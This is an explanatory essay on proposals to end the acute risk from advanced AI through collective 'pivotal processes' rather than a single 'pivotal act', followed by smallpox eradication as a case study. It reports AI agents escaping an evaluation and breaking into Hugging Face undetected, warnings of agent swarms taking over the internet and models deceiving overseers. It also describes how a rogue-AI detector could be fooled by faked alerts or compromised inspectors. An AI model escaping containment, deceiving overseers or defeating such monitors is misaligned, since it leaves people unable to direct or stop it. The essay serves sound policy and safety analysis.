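# Pivotal processes: ending the acute risk from advanced AI by collective action

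## What a pivotal process is

A pivotal process is a set of separate actions by many states, companies and institutions that together end the period when one badly built or misused artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause an irreversible global catastrophe. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea in June 2022 as an alternative to the "pivotal act", in which a single actor achieves the same result.

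The dangerous interval is usually called the acute risk period, the time during which a single dangerous AI project anywhere could cause such a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was using the phrase by 2017. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity does not yet know what long-run future it should want, so it needs a stable period in which to find out. The acute risk period has to end before that stable period can begin, MIRI reasoned, because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably make them badly. MIRI thought the most likely way to end the acute risk period was for one careful project, ahead of its rivals, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better) and use it to develop some protective technology. Critch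 also wanted to end the acute risk period but disagreed with this way of doing it.

### Why one failure might be enough

According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the stated goal of the leading AI companies is to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Several companies are pursuing it at once. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, describes two ways this could lead to disaster. The first is misuse, in which someone with criminal aims uses AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, stress this risk and warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors. The second is loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI defined this in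 practical terms in September 2026 as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

Limited losses of control have already happened. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has since warned that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months. The estimated damage would be hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

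That would be a disaster, but the world could recover from it, and the case for an acute risk period needs something worse. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, has written that the pace of progress could bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in a very short time. His warning appears in 凤凰网's *外媒：AI末日论甚嚣尘上，美科技巨头为何管不住AI？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times. The summary adds that no runaway system is known to have done lasting damage and that many AI researchers think the threat is exaggerated. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) see the recorded incidents as grounds for tighter oversight, not panic. The incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems, but whether such a loss could be permanent is still disputed.

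The best-known version of that argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he observed that science normally advances through failed attempts, but that engineers cannot learn this way from an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but those lessons may not carry over, and they must get the first truly dangerous system right. A researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expects models smarter than their overseers to trick them, at which point many existing safeguards would stop working.

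Yudkowsky's other premise is that the number of actors able to destroy the world will grow, because AI chips are everywhere and the methods for using them keep improving and becoming public. He wrote that two years after the leading actor gains this ability, five more will have it, followed by ever weaker actors. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. He did not derive the two years or the five actors, so these figures should not be relied on, but his argument requires only that more actors gain the ability over time. The argument also explains why one conscientious company cannot solve the problem alone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, said in the discussion of *AI for AI safety* (2025) that one actor may be cautious enough and good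 enough at judging risk, while another might not be.

### Outcome, act and process

From these premises Yudkowsky concluded that whoever first has AGI must use it for a pivotal act, a single very large action that prevents everyone else from building a lethal system. His usual example was "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train and run AI). He did not recommend this, but chose it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take. He thought no gentler version existed, because any AI powerful enough to stop other developers would also be dangerous.

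Critch had criticized this line of thought in “Pivotal Act” Intentions (April 2022). He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects keep running after the first safe AGI is built, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first laboratory should therefore shut down the others by force. He argued that a laboratory with that plan has to recruit people who are willing to sabotage other companies. Such people make poor partners for outsiders and come to distrust each other as the team grows. When staff change jobs, rivals hear of the plan, fear for their property and safety, and take greater risks to get to AGI first. The shutdown itself is also dangerous, because the AGI that carries it out might be deceiving its owners.

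Critch also thought the laboratory would have outside help. Well before AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring about regulation. The plan depends heavily on their acting on such a demonstration, and in 2022 it was a guess that they would.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch gave the alternative a name. His distinction has three terms:

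- A *pivotal outcome* is a state of the world in which the acute risk period is over.
- A *pivotal act* is one large action by a single actor that brings about a pivotal outcome.
- A *pivotal process* is many actions by separate actors that jointly bring about a pivotal outcome.

The same outcome can come about either way. If one institution builds a worldwide protective system and imposes it on everyone, that is a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately design, build and install the parts, each in its own jurisdiction, that is a pivotal process, even if the finished system is identical. (Critch's own illustration, an "AI immune system" for the internet, drew the reply that it was too vague to judge.)

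Critch argued that a pivotal process is both safer and easier than unilateral action. It is safer because it can proceed piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. It is easier because it gives nobody reason to raise the alarm about a small group planning to transform the world unilaterally, and no laboratory has to staff itself with people who think like "villains", a term he took from John Wentworth. He granted that an outcome is usually harder to reach through many actors than through one, but he argued that this outcome is an exception because the unilateral route provokes so much resistance. He said explicitly that he was not arguing that humanity would succeed.

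That disclaimer deserves more weight than it usually gets, because both claims are comparisons, and a process could be safer and easier than a pivotal act and still not be enough. Critch valued the piecemeal quality of such a process, and partial measures do leave room to notice and correct mistakes. But until the later measures are in place, the actors they would restrain carry on as before.

### Would rivals hold back?

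A process needs participants, and rivals in an AI race may have reason to slow down. The common objection that they never will assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Carlsmith shows in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the incentives can be different. Suppose two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the resulting world is a compromise between the two countries' preferences.

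Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and a world led by your own country is worth 1. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.5 to you, while holding back is worth 0.4 times the value you put on a world led by the rival, which is certainly less, so you rush. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, while joint restraint is worth 0.9 times the value you put on the compromise world. Joint restraint is better if you value the compromise at more than about 0.56. In that case, each side wants to do whatever the other is doing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

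A stag hunt gives more reason for hope than a prisoner's dilemma, but its outcome depends heavily on what each side expects of the other. A government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat makes cheating more likely. Carlsmith offers the numbers as an illustration and does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down. He also notes that the model fails for an actor who does not believe in the danger, since that actor will rush whatever others do and will not want a joint slowdown.

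### What a process could consist of

Critch largely left open what a pivotal process would involve. Later proposals add five main components, most of which concern what Carlsmith calls collective restraint, as opposed to restraint by a single company, which can spend its lead on safety work or drop out of the race.

The mildest component is a shared safety norm, under which developers publicly commit to the safeguards they must have in place before reaching each dangerous level of capability. Law makes such commitments compulsory. Carlsmith would forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, to at least the level of detail expected in nuclear power or commercial flight. He is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country, because solving coordination problems among private actors is a normal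 part of what states do. Controls on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, are another way to constrain developers, because the most advanced work needs very large amounts of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain.

National laws don't bind other countries, so some proposals look to international agreement. Carlsmith points to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency as existing models, but notes that no world body can regulate states as a state regulates companies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a regime that doesn't rely on consent, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rival states deters dangerous projects. Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable because it fails as soon as one country learns to defend itself. MIRI once put its hopes in a single careful project, but has since turned to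 collective action and set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

The last component is AI itself, used for safety research, risk evaluation and the mechanisms of restraint. *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to help enormously with these tasks but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith is unsure whether developers can benefit from this sweet spot, and doubts that they could do so for long.

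### Ending a threat and managing it

Managing a threat means holding down the yearly risk for as long as the effort lasts, while ending it means reducing the risk so far that the total risk over all future years stays small. Emptying a bucket under a leaking pipe every evening manages the leak, and replacing the pipe ends it. The difference matters because even a low yearly chance of catastrophe adds up if it never falls.

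A pivotal outcome must end the acute risk from AI. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* usefully defines this "endgame" as the point where AI poses almost no existential risk, whether permanently or only for the time people need to plan the future carefully. The second half of that definition allows temporary measures, provided that someone uses the time to end the risk. Carlsmith sees restraint in roughly this way. He doubts that any coalition could hold back AI for decades, because many actors might come to build it unsafely, a change of political leadership can easily take a country out of an agreement, and a ban on research into algorithms is hard to verify. He therefore wants the time used for research on making AI systems safe, with a fresh decision at each new level of capability about whether to proceed.

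### Speed, coverage and durability

Three tests help to tell whether a process could deliver a pivotal outcome.

One test of a pivotal process is speed, meaning whether it becomes binding before the danger arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported in late November 2026 that no AI system could yet design and build its own successors without human help. It also reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. As AI does more of the work, people may have less time to evaluate each new model before the next one appears.

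*Coverage* is the proportion of capable actors, meaning those able to cause the catastrophe, that the process actually restrains. A state that signs an agreement but secretly carries on does not count as restrained. If one project is enough to cause the catastrophe, a regime that restrains nineteen out of twenty capable actors may still fail, and the number of capable actors tends to rise.

*Durability* is whether the result holds after attention fades. A frightened public and a series of alarming incidents can produce rules that later governments and executives find expensive or inconvenient.

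It is hard to do well on all three at once. A few companies can reach an agreement within weeks, but it leaves out everyone else, while a treaty broad enough to include the hold-outs takes time to negotiate.

Pivotal processes tend to fail through capture, erosion or fragmentation. Capture occurs when a rule or body comes to serve those it ought to restrain. Erosion occurs when a commitment weakens over time through amendment, delay, exceptions or non-enforcement. Fragmentation occurs when gaps or conflicts between jurisdictions or developers leave some actors unbound. Fixing fragmentation can make capture more dangerous, because an authority strong enough to bind every AI project on Earth also concentrates power over AI in whoever controls that authority. This is close to Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint.

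## The AI immune system and the objection that it was not a plan

The worry about who would control a worldwide authority over AI is as old as the idea of a pivotal process. It appeared in June 2022 in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in reply to the one example Critch offered.

Critch imagined an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, was far more secure. The system would also include a network of non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics. If any infrastructure appeared to be running a rogue AI agent, the emitters would physically shut it down. Several states and companies could each build a part of the system.

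He wrote that the example needed "a lot more details and improvements". He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would be enough to put humanity on a safe path, so that they could discuss how such an outcome might come about. Philosophers often set one question aside like this to examine another, but it worked badly here because most of his critics' questions were about the assumption itself.

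### Who would run it

Yudkowsky answered with a series of hostile questions. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and how it would monitor every computer in the world. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are frightening. He argued that a proposal sounds gentler when its author leaves out the details, and cited George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language". He said nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

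Yudkowsky added the dictatorship; Critch had described separate states and companies each doing a part. But the question about refusal doesn't depend on a dictatorship. Suppose forty countries install emitters and one declines. A rogue AI can run in that country, so the others must either accept that risk or disable the country's computers by force, much as outsiders would under a pivotal act.

A pseudonymous commenter, anonymousaisafety, who described a career in hardware and software systems, thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons probably rely on chemical warheads, so "emitter" was a euphemism for something close to a missile. The commenter pointed out that a system based in the United States might have to fire into China or Russia if it located a rogue AI there, and that a false alarm would mean a strike on an innocent target. A state could avoid this by fitting shutdown devices inside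 its own data centres, but these would cover only places whose governments had already agreed.

### Whether a detector could work

The other half of Critch's example, the secure internet, withstood criticism better. Yudkowsky had asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AI had made every system formally unhackable, even against attacks such as Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by exploiting hardware flaws. According to anonymousaisafety, this made security look more hopeless than it is. A Rowhammer attacker normally has to run code on the target, know exactly which hardware and software it uses, and work undisturbed for minutes to days. The commenter wrote that dozens of researchers had reproduced the attack in the eight years since its discovery, but nobody had recorded a criminal or spy using it. Engineers can already build effectively unhackable systems by putting the code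 in memory that nobody can rewrite, refusing all outside programs, and having several computers check each other's results. Satellites can work this way, but most consumer devices don't because their buyers want other things.

A detector of rogue AI cannot protect itself by refusing outside input, because its job is to read whatever traffic arrives, including traffic that a hostile AI has written to break it. The same commenter sketched a design that would limit the damage:

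- Many computers share the work of inspection, so that capturing one of them gains an attacker little.
- Each passes its alerts, in a fixed format and through a separate simple device, to a central supervisor that has no connection to the wider network.
- Each also sends a signal perhaps a hundred times a second, so that the supervisor notices at once if it crashes.
- People review every alert before the system takes any action.

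An attacker could still fake an alert and so choose where the weapon fires. It could also take over an inspecting computer and have it keep sending normal signals while reporting nothing. The detector might also miss a rogue AI without being attacked. The commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour.

Another participant in the thread argued that every version of the detector has a problem. An imprecise detector will either shut down everybody's computers or let rogue AIs through, depending on how easily it fires. A precise detector might avoid both problems, but its makers have to decide whether to update it. If they don't, they must get a very hard problem right the first time, with no chance to test the detector against newer AI. If they do, a rogue AI can attack the people and software that produce the updates.

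"Precise" is a demanding requirement. In a hypothetical case, a detector that checks ten million computers a day and wrongly flags one in a billion would trigger a mistaken shutdown about every hundred days. That might be tolerable if the shutdown means cutting the power for an hour, but not if it means a missile strike. The risk from updates is a weaker objection by itself, since antivirus companies face the same risk and their products are still useful. But antivirus software only manages a threat. A detector meant to end the acute risk period has to meet a much higher standard, because a single miss could be catastrophic.

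### Bensinger's four reasons

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, had no quarrel with thinking about pivotal processes, and called their introduction "awesome". He objected to searching only among them. He gave four reasons:

1. He guessed that something local, sudden and act-like would prove necessary, even if it was much less extreme than burning all GPUs.
2. The problem is already so hard that nobody should narrow the range of options further.
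3. Talk of processes would encourage contraptions in the style of Rube Goldberg, the cartoonist of absurdly complicated machines, with so many steps and actors that people could no longer see the flaws.
4. The extra actors would bring design by committee, and the delay might doom projects that would otherwise have succeeded.

His first reason is a forecast, and people who expect slower and more gradual progress in AI will not share it. His second reason is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who considers only acts.

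The third depends on how the parts of a plan fit together. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. But if three independent safeguards each stop 70% of rogue systems, and any one of them is enough, together they stop about 97%. More actors can therefore make a plan weaker or stronger. In Critch's example, extra detectors would add protection unless one trick fooled them all, but every country would need to install emitters, so any one country could make the plan fail.

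Bensinger's worry about delay depends on whether a "safer" action is one that is unlikely to cause harm or one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration's restriction of COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The restriction prevented whatever harm bad tests might have done, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm. Critch had called a process safer because it can proceed piece by piece. Bensinger would reply that this caution would not help if AGI arrives before the process finishes. He expected an AGI system to destroy the world within a few years of AGI's invention unless some pivotal act or process finished before then.

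He also objected that Critch's word "villains" might stigmatize pivotal acts. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one, he argued, making the subject shameful would leave people unprepared for that case. He wanted people to discuss less destructive acts, such as using AGI to create fast-running digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. Another commenter warned that openly planning a pivotal act makes decision-makers less likely to trust the AI safety community, which needs their cooperation. Both harms are real, and nobody in the thread tried to measure either.

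### An advantage without an example

One commenter objected to the logic of Critch's argument, writing that any advantages of a distributed process are "moot if there are no good concrete instantiations". The commenter compared the immune system with the standard pivotal act, which leaves no other actor with the hardware to build AGI. The commenter thought it was clear why that would make the world safe from AGI and, in principle, how an AGI could do it, but could not see how anyone would build the immune system or why it would be enough.

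This objection goes further than a request for more detail. Critch compared two ways of reaching the same outcome, and that comparison only works if both can reach it. The commenter suspected that the outcomes a single powerful actor can achieve are very different from those a crowd of states and companies can achieve. If the crowd can't reach the outcome Critch had in mind, the collective route doesn't help, even if it is safer.

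Another participant argued that once an organisation has an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably does what its owners want, it can ask the system which route is best, so the organisation's earlier attitude to pivotal acts would hardly matter. Critch would then have to argue that many actors can finish a process before a unilateral act is possible. This participant thought a crash programme to solve the technical problem was much more likely to work. Someone answered that the process might prevent anyone from building autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment. That reply is coherent, but it requires the process to take effect before anyone can build autonomous AGI, a deadline that Critch never mentioned.

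### The replies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the idea of a pivotal act was too narrow. As he understood it, the definition excluded questions such as which class of small shifts would together change how developers behave. His example was a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

The definition is looser than Kulveit supposed. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and doesn't require them to be sudden or violent. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked about a forum comment that shifts the debate and eventually leads to a solution of the alignment problem. The comment would count as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition but not under Critch's, which requires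 a large action that is sufficient by itself. Kulveit was still right that people who look for single decisive actions will overlook a thousand small shifts that matter only in combination, because none of those shifts is a pivotal act under either definition.

Suppose that such shifts lead a fifth of the remaining careless developers to reform each year. After five years about a third of them are still careless, and after ten years about a tenth. That would be a great success against a problem like air pollution, where the harm depends on the total, but if a single project is enough to cause a catastrophe, the last tenth may be all that matters. Small shifts would have to add up until the holdouts could no longer continue, perhaps because nobody would sell them chips or insure them. Kulveit spoke of moving an equilibrium, which allows for this, but he did not describe how it would happen.

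Kulveit traced the disagreement to expectations about continuity. He said people at MIRI expected sharp turns, both in what AI can do and in how the world might be saved, whereas he gave more weight to gradual change. Bensinger denied holding any general belief in sharp turns and said he was reasoning about AGI in particular. Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%, and Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process. Neither derived his figure, so the estimates don't help settle the disagreement.

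Critch had some support inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a separate discussion, a member of its alignment team wrote that most of the team would probably give a low probability to a pivotal act being necessary, if that means a discrete action by a small group that "flips the gameboard". This person said the team disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the facts, but also disliked the framing, partly for Critch's reasons. This is one member's impression of colleagues' opinions. It suggests that specialists did not agree on the need for a pivotal act, though doubting that need does not provide a process that works.

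Critch's defenders could also point out that "burn all GPUs" was no plan either. Bensinger called it a "toy proposal" and conceded that people had done very little serious analysis of the possible pathways. Yudkowsky's placeholder specified a clear result but no believable way of reaching it, while Critch's specified roughly who would do the work but not what would make the result safe. Yudkowsky's result is also incomplete, because factories can make more chips. Bensinger later wrote that a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster. He said it has to begin an indefinite pause on the spread of AGI, and accepted that this pause would be an ongoing process. Whoever burned the GPUs would therefore face Yudkowsky's own questions about monitoring, refusal and control.

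### What the objection refutes

The immune system was not a plan, and Critch had more or less admitted this in advance. Whether the objection also defeats the idea of a pivotal process depends on how strong a claim Yudkowsky was making. A commenter found two readings of his reply. The modest one is that nobody could currently name a strategy that achieves a pivotal outcome and is acceptable to mainstream politics, and the extreme one is that no practical strategy of this kind exists.

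The thread supports the modest reading, as of June 2022. It offers very little support for the extreme one, since the failure of a single admitted placeholder is weak evidence about every possible process. The closest thing to a general argument is a passage from *AGI Ruin* that Critch quoted with partial approval. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that people cannot simply solve the problem now because opponents of roughly equal strength don't want it solved. That is a serious obstacle for a laboratory, but a less decisive one for a coalition of governments, which can already close a data centre without AGI and would grow by winning over some of those opponents. The main difficulties would then be persuasion and enforcement, and they may still be too great.

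Critch's claim that a process is *easier* because it causes less alarm is less convincing. If forty governments announced that they would watch every computer and disable the suspicious ones, that would cause a lot of alarm too. Dividing up the work removes the fear of one reckless laboratory but not the fear of the system itself. His criticisms of laboratories that plan pivotal acts still hold, because they don't depend on the immune system.

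### What a specified process must state

Most of the questions in the thread fall under six headings, and a proposal that answers the questions under all six is specific enough to judge. Later proposals for an internationally verified halt to developing superintelligence answer far more of these questions than Critch did.

1. *End state.* The proposal has to describe the world afterwards and explain why no single project could then cause the catastrophe. Bensinger later asked what would happen once a consumer's own computer could train a world-destroying AGI. One respondent expected governments and companies to keep stronger AI than individuals have, and to contain a rogue system by denying it resources. That is a different end state from one in which nobody can build such a system, and it needs different institutions.
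2. *Actors.* It has to name the states, companies and institutions whose participation is essential, and say who gives the orders. "Several states and companies" is too loose for anyone to estimate coverage.
3. *Order of steps.* Some sequences are dangerous. A state that installs emitters before it has a reliable detector has built a weapon with no way to aim it. The proposal should also estimate how long each step takes, so that readers can compare the total with the time available.
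4. *Trigger.* The participants need to know what event or evidence sets each stage in motion, how often a false alarm is acceptable, and who confirms an alert before anyone acts on it.
5. *Treatment of refusers.* The choices include persuasion, payment, trade penalties, sabotage and war. If the proposal relies on force, it has to say who may use it and against what. If it rules force out, it has to explain why the remaining gap is tolerable.
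6. *Exit condition.* Emergency powers need a stated end, such as proof that developers can build powerful AI safely, and somebody other than the holders of those powers has to judge whether the condition is met. If the powers lapse too early, the danger returns. If they never lapse, the people who control the emitters keep a permanent ability to switch off anyone's computers.

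## The eradication of smallpox

The campaign against smallpox aimed for zero cases anywhere in the world, a goal that anyone could understand and check. The campaign is also the clearest example of many governments jointly ending a threat that each had previously only managed. In 1967 smallpox infected an estimated 10–15 million people and probably killed 1.5–2 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, where member states decide the policy of the World Health Organization (WHO), confirmed that the disease was gone.

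The fullest account is WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988). Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who led the campaign from Geneva, helped write it, and the book concentrates on their years in charge.

### A resolution without money

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, soon after his country resumed active membership of WHO. Compulsory vaccination had stopped smallpox inside the Soviet Union by 1936, but infections kept arriving from Afghanistan and Iran. Zhdanov argued that countries free of the disease were spending large sums on permanent protection, and that eradicating it everywhere would cost less. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal unanimously in 1959.

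The plan was to vaccinate 80% of the people in infected areas within four to five years. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history, WHO estimated the cost at about $98 million but budgeted only about $190,000 for smallpox in 1960. Until 1966 it had at most one medical officer at headquarters and five in the field working on the disease. Even so, in the years before the well-known part of the eradication effort, national campaigns reduced the number of countries where smallpox circulated continuously from 59 in 1959 to 31 in early 1967.

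In 1966 WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million a year for an intensified programme. The Soviet Union instead backed a French proposal with about $1 million for smallpox, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. Both proposals failed, and Candau's passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Candau himself believed eradication was impossible. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Pox on Smallpox*, he insisted on an American director so that the United States would take the blame for the failure. The job went to Henderson, from the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC).

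### What the two superpowers gained

American support began almost by accident. The US government had asked the CDC to help with measles vaccination in West Africa, and Henderson's team replied with a larger proposal that included smallpox, expecting it to be rejected. But President Lyndon Johnson wanted a project for International Cooperation Year, as War on the Rocks recounts, and his staff chose this one. The United States then paid for programmes across western and central Africa and became the largest donor. The Soviet Union gave 25 million doses of vaccine a year throughout the campaign, and a Soviet physician worked in Henderson's small headquarters unit.

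CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, written with the Brookings Institution, offers US-Soviet cooperation against smallpox as a model for the United States and China. That cooperation shows that hostile governments can run a technical programme together for a decade, but neither side had to give up anything it valued. In 1968 the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself against a disease it no longer had, and nine Americans died from complications of the vaccine. Once the world stopped vaccinating, the country saved the equivalent of its entire contribution to the eradication programme every 26 days.

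### From vaccinating everyone to finding outbreaks

A mass vaccination campaign could meet its target and still miss many people. India had about 513 million people in 1967, so vaccinating 80% of them would leave about 100 million unvaccinated. Reported coverage was also often wrong. In parts of western Nigeria, officials reported enough vaccinations to cover 80% of the population, but surveys found vaccination scars on fewer than 40%.

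Field studies in Pakistan, Nigeria and India suggested a better method. Smallpox spread more slowly than most experts believed, and usually only through close face-to-face contact. Patients couldn't infect anyone until they had a rash, and 10 to 14 days passed between one case and the next. Cases therefore clustered among people who knew each other. The method that followed from these facts, called surveillance and containment, worked like this:

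1. Every clinic and hospital sent a weekly report of its smallpox cases, even if it had none. Clinics that sent nothing were usually the least effective ones.
2. When a clinic reported a case, a mobile team went to the village, confirmed the diagnosis and searched for others.
3. The team isolated the patients and vaccinated their contacts and most people living nearby. In Nepal, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, staff stood guard at infected houses to keep patients in and unvaccinated visitors out.
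4. The team asked where the first patient had caught the disease, then went there and repeated the process.
5. Staff watched the area for new cases. From 1974 the target was to begin containment within 48 hours of discovering an outbreak, with no new cases more than 17 days later.

The method made the task finite because every case of smallpox came from an earlier case. If cases in a chain of infection are about two weeks apart, one unbroken chain produces at least 25–50 cases a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore has no more than 10–20 chains, and a few competent teams can find and break that many. A broken chain cannot restart by itself. Mass vaccination has no such end point, because every newborn is another person to vaccinate.

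Mass vaccination still helped alongside containment because widespread immunity left fewer outbreaks for the teams to contain. Writing in Healio (2013), Henderson recalled that some colleagues wanted to end mass vaccination and devote all resources to surveillance, but he pointed out that many nations had eliminated smallpox before the global campaign began.

National directors were slow to accept the new method, and staff had to demonstrate it again in one country after another. In India, supervisors treated each reported case as proof that the local vaccination campaign had failed and punished health workers for reporting it, so the workers hid cases. The method depended on honest reports and could not work until the punishments stopped.

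### The last chains

The campaign had no single, military-style commander. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* describes a WHO staff of at most 150 professionals trying to coordinate national programmes that at times employed 150,000 workers. WHO could only persuade reluctant governments, sometimes by going directly to the head of state. Several governments in western Asia suppressed reports of cases because they feared trade and travel restrictions. Coercion within countries had mixed results. Forcing patients into hospital led many families to hide them, but requiring vaccination before people received food worked quickly in crowded refugee camps.

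By 1973 smallpox circulated continuously in only five countries, but the campaign had serious setbacks. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but returning refugees brought the disease back after the war of independence. Ethiopia contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but people fleeing war carried the virus into Somalia, where the last chain of transmission ended in 1977.

Health officials then had to be sure enough that smallpox was gone to stop vaccinating. From 1973, international commissions of scientists visited 63 countries, each at least two years after its last known infection, to judge whether the local system would have detected smallpox if it were still there. *Lessons and Benefits*, the history's closing chapter, puts international spending from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million and spending by the infected countries at about $200 million. In 1967 alone, smallpox cost the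 world more than $1.35 billion, mostly in lost production from early deaths.

### Why malaria and polio have been harder

World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016) credits diplomacy, flexibility and cooperation for the achievement, since the vaccine had existed since the eighteenth century. That undersells both the science and the luck. Smallpox had an unusual combination of features:

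- It had no animal reservoir, meaning no other species in which the virus could survive and from which it could return to people. WHO spent years checking this, because the discovery of yellow fever in wild animals had ruined an earlier eradication campaign.
- Its rash was so distinctive that villagers could recognise it, and people infected without symptoms did not pass it on.
- The vaccine was cheap and survived tropical heat, and a single dose gave long protection.
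- Almost nobody profited from the disease. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a use for the virus, and traditional practitioners in Africa and Asia kept infected scabs for inoculation, but no industry depended on smallpox.

The malaria programme had far more money and enthusiasm but lacked several of these advantages. WHO began it in 1955 with a plan to spray the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that killed the mosquitoes carrying the disease. Some mosquitoes were already becoming resistant, and planners took this as a reason to finish quickly. They wrote detailed manuals, applied nearly the same plan in every country and neglected research into alternatives. When Wilbur Downs, a researcher in Mexico, warned officials that the clay in adobe walls broke down DDT, the campaign's leading advocate, Fred Soper, took him by the neck and shook him.

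The supposedly global malaria programme also left out Africa south of the Sahara. Spending from all sources between 1957 and 1967 was an estimated $1.4 billion, several times what the smallpox campaign would cost. In 1969 WHO changed its strategy to controlling malaria wherever it could not be eradicated quickly, and the main donors withdrew soon afterwards. The failure also hurt the smallpox campaign, because UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, refused to support another eradication effort.

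Polio has come much closer to eradication. The World Health Assembly adopted the goal in 1988, and wild polio cases have since fallen by 99.9%, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Two of the three wild strains are gone. But only about one infection in 200 leads to paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. The oral vaccine needs refrigeration and several doses, so vaccinators must reach the same children repeatedly.

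That requirement gives local authorities and armed groups a great deal of power over the result. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) counted 48 wild cases worldwide by late October 2026, compared with 52 in the whole of 2025. Afghanistan's count had already doubled from 21 to 42, while Pakistan's had fallen from 31 to six. (Another October report, from UA.News, gives Pakistan seven cases.) The Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, after years in which Afghan cases had been in single figures. The ban probably explains much of the rise, although a former UNICEF official also blames poor public awareness and shortcomings in the vaccination campaigns.

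In Pakistan, militants have falsely claimed that vaccination is a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children. The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025* reports that attacks have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s. After 38 years, polio is still a managed threat, and it will remain one as long as there are even a few places that vaccinators cannot safely or freely enter.

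### What remained after 1980

Laboratories kept smallpox virus after the disease was eradicated from the population. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after catching it from a laboratory in her building. Two official stocks of the virus remain, at the CDC in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO member states have repeatedly postponed destroying them, and nobody can prove that no other stock exists.

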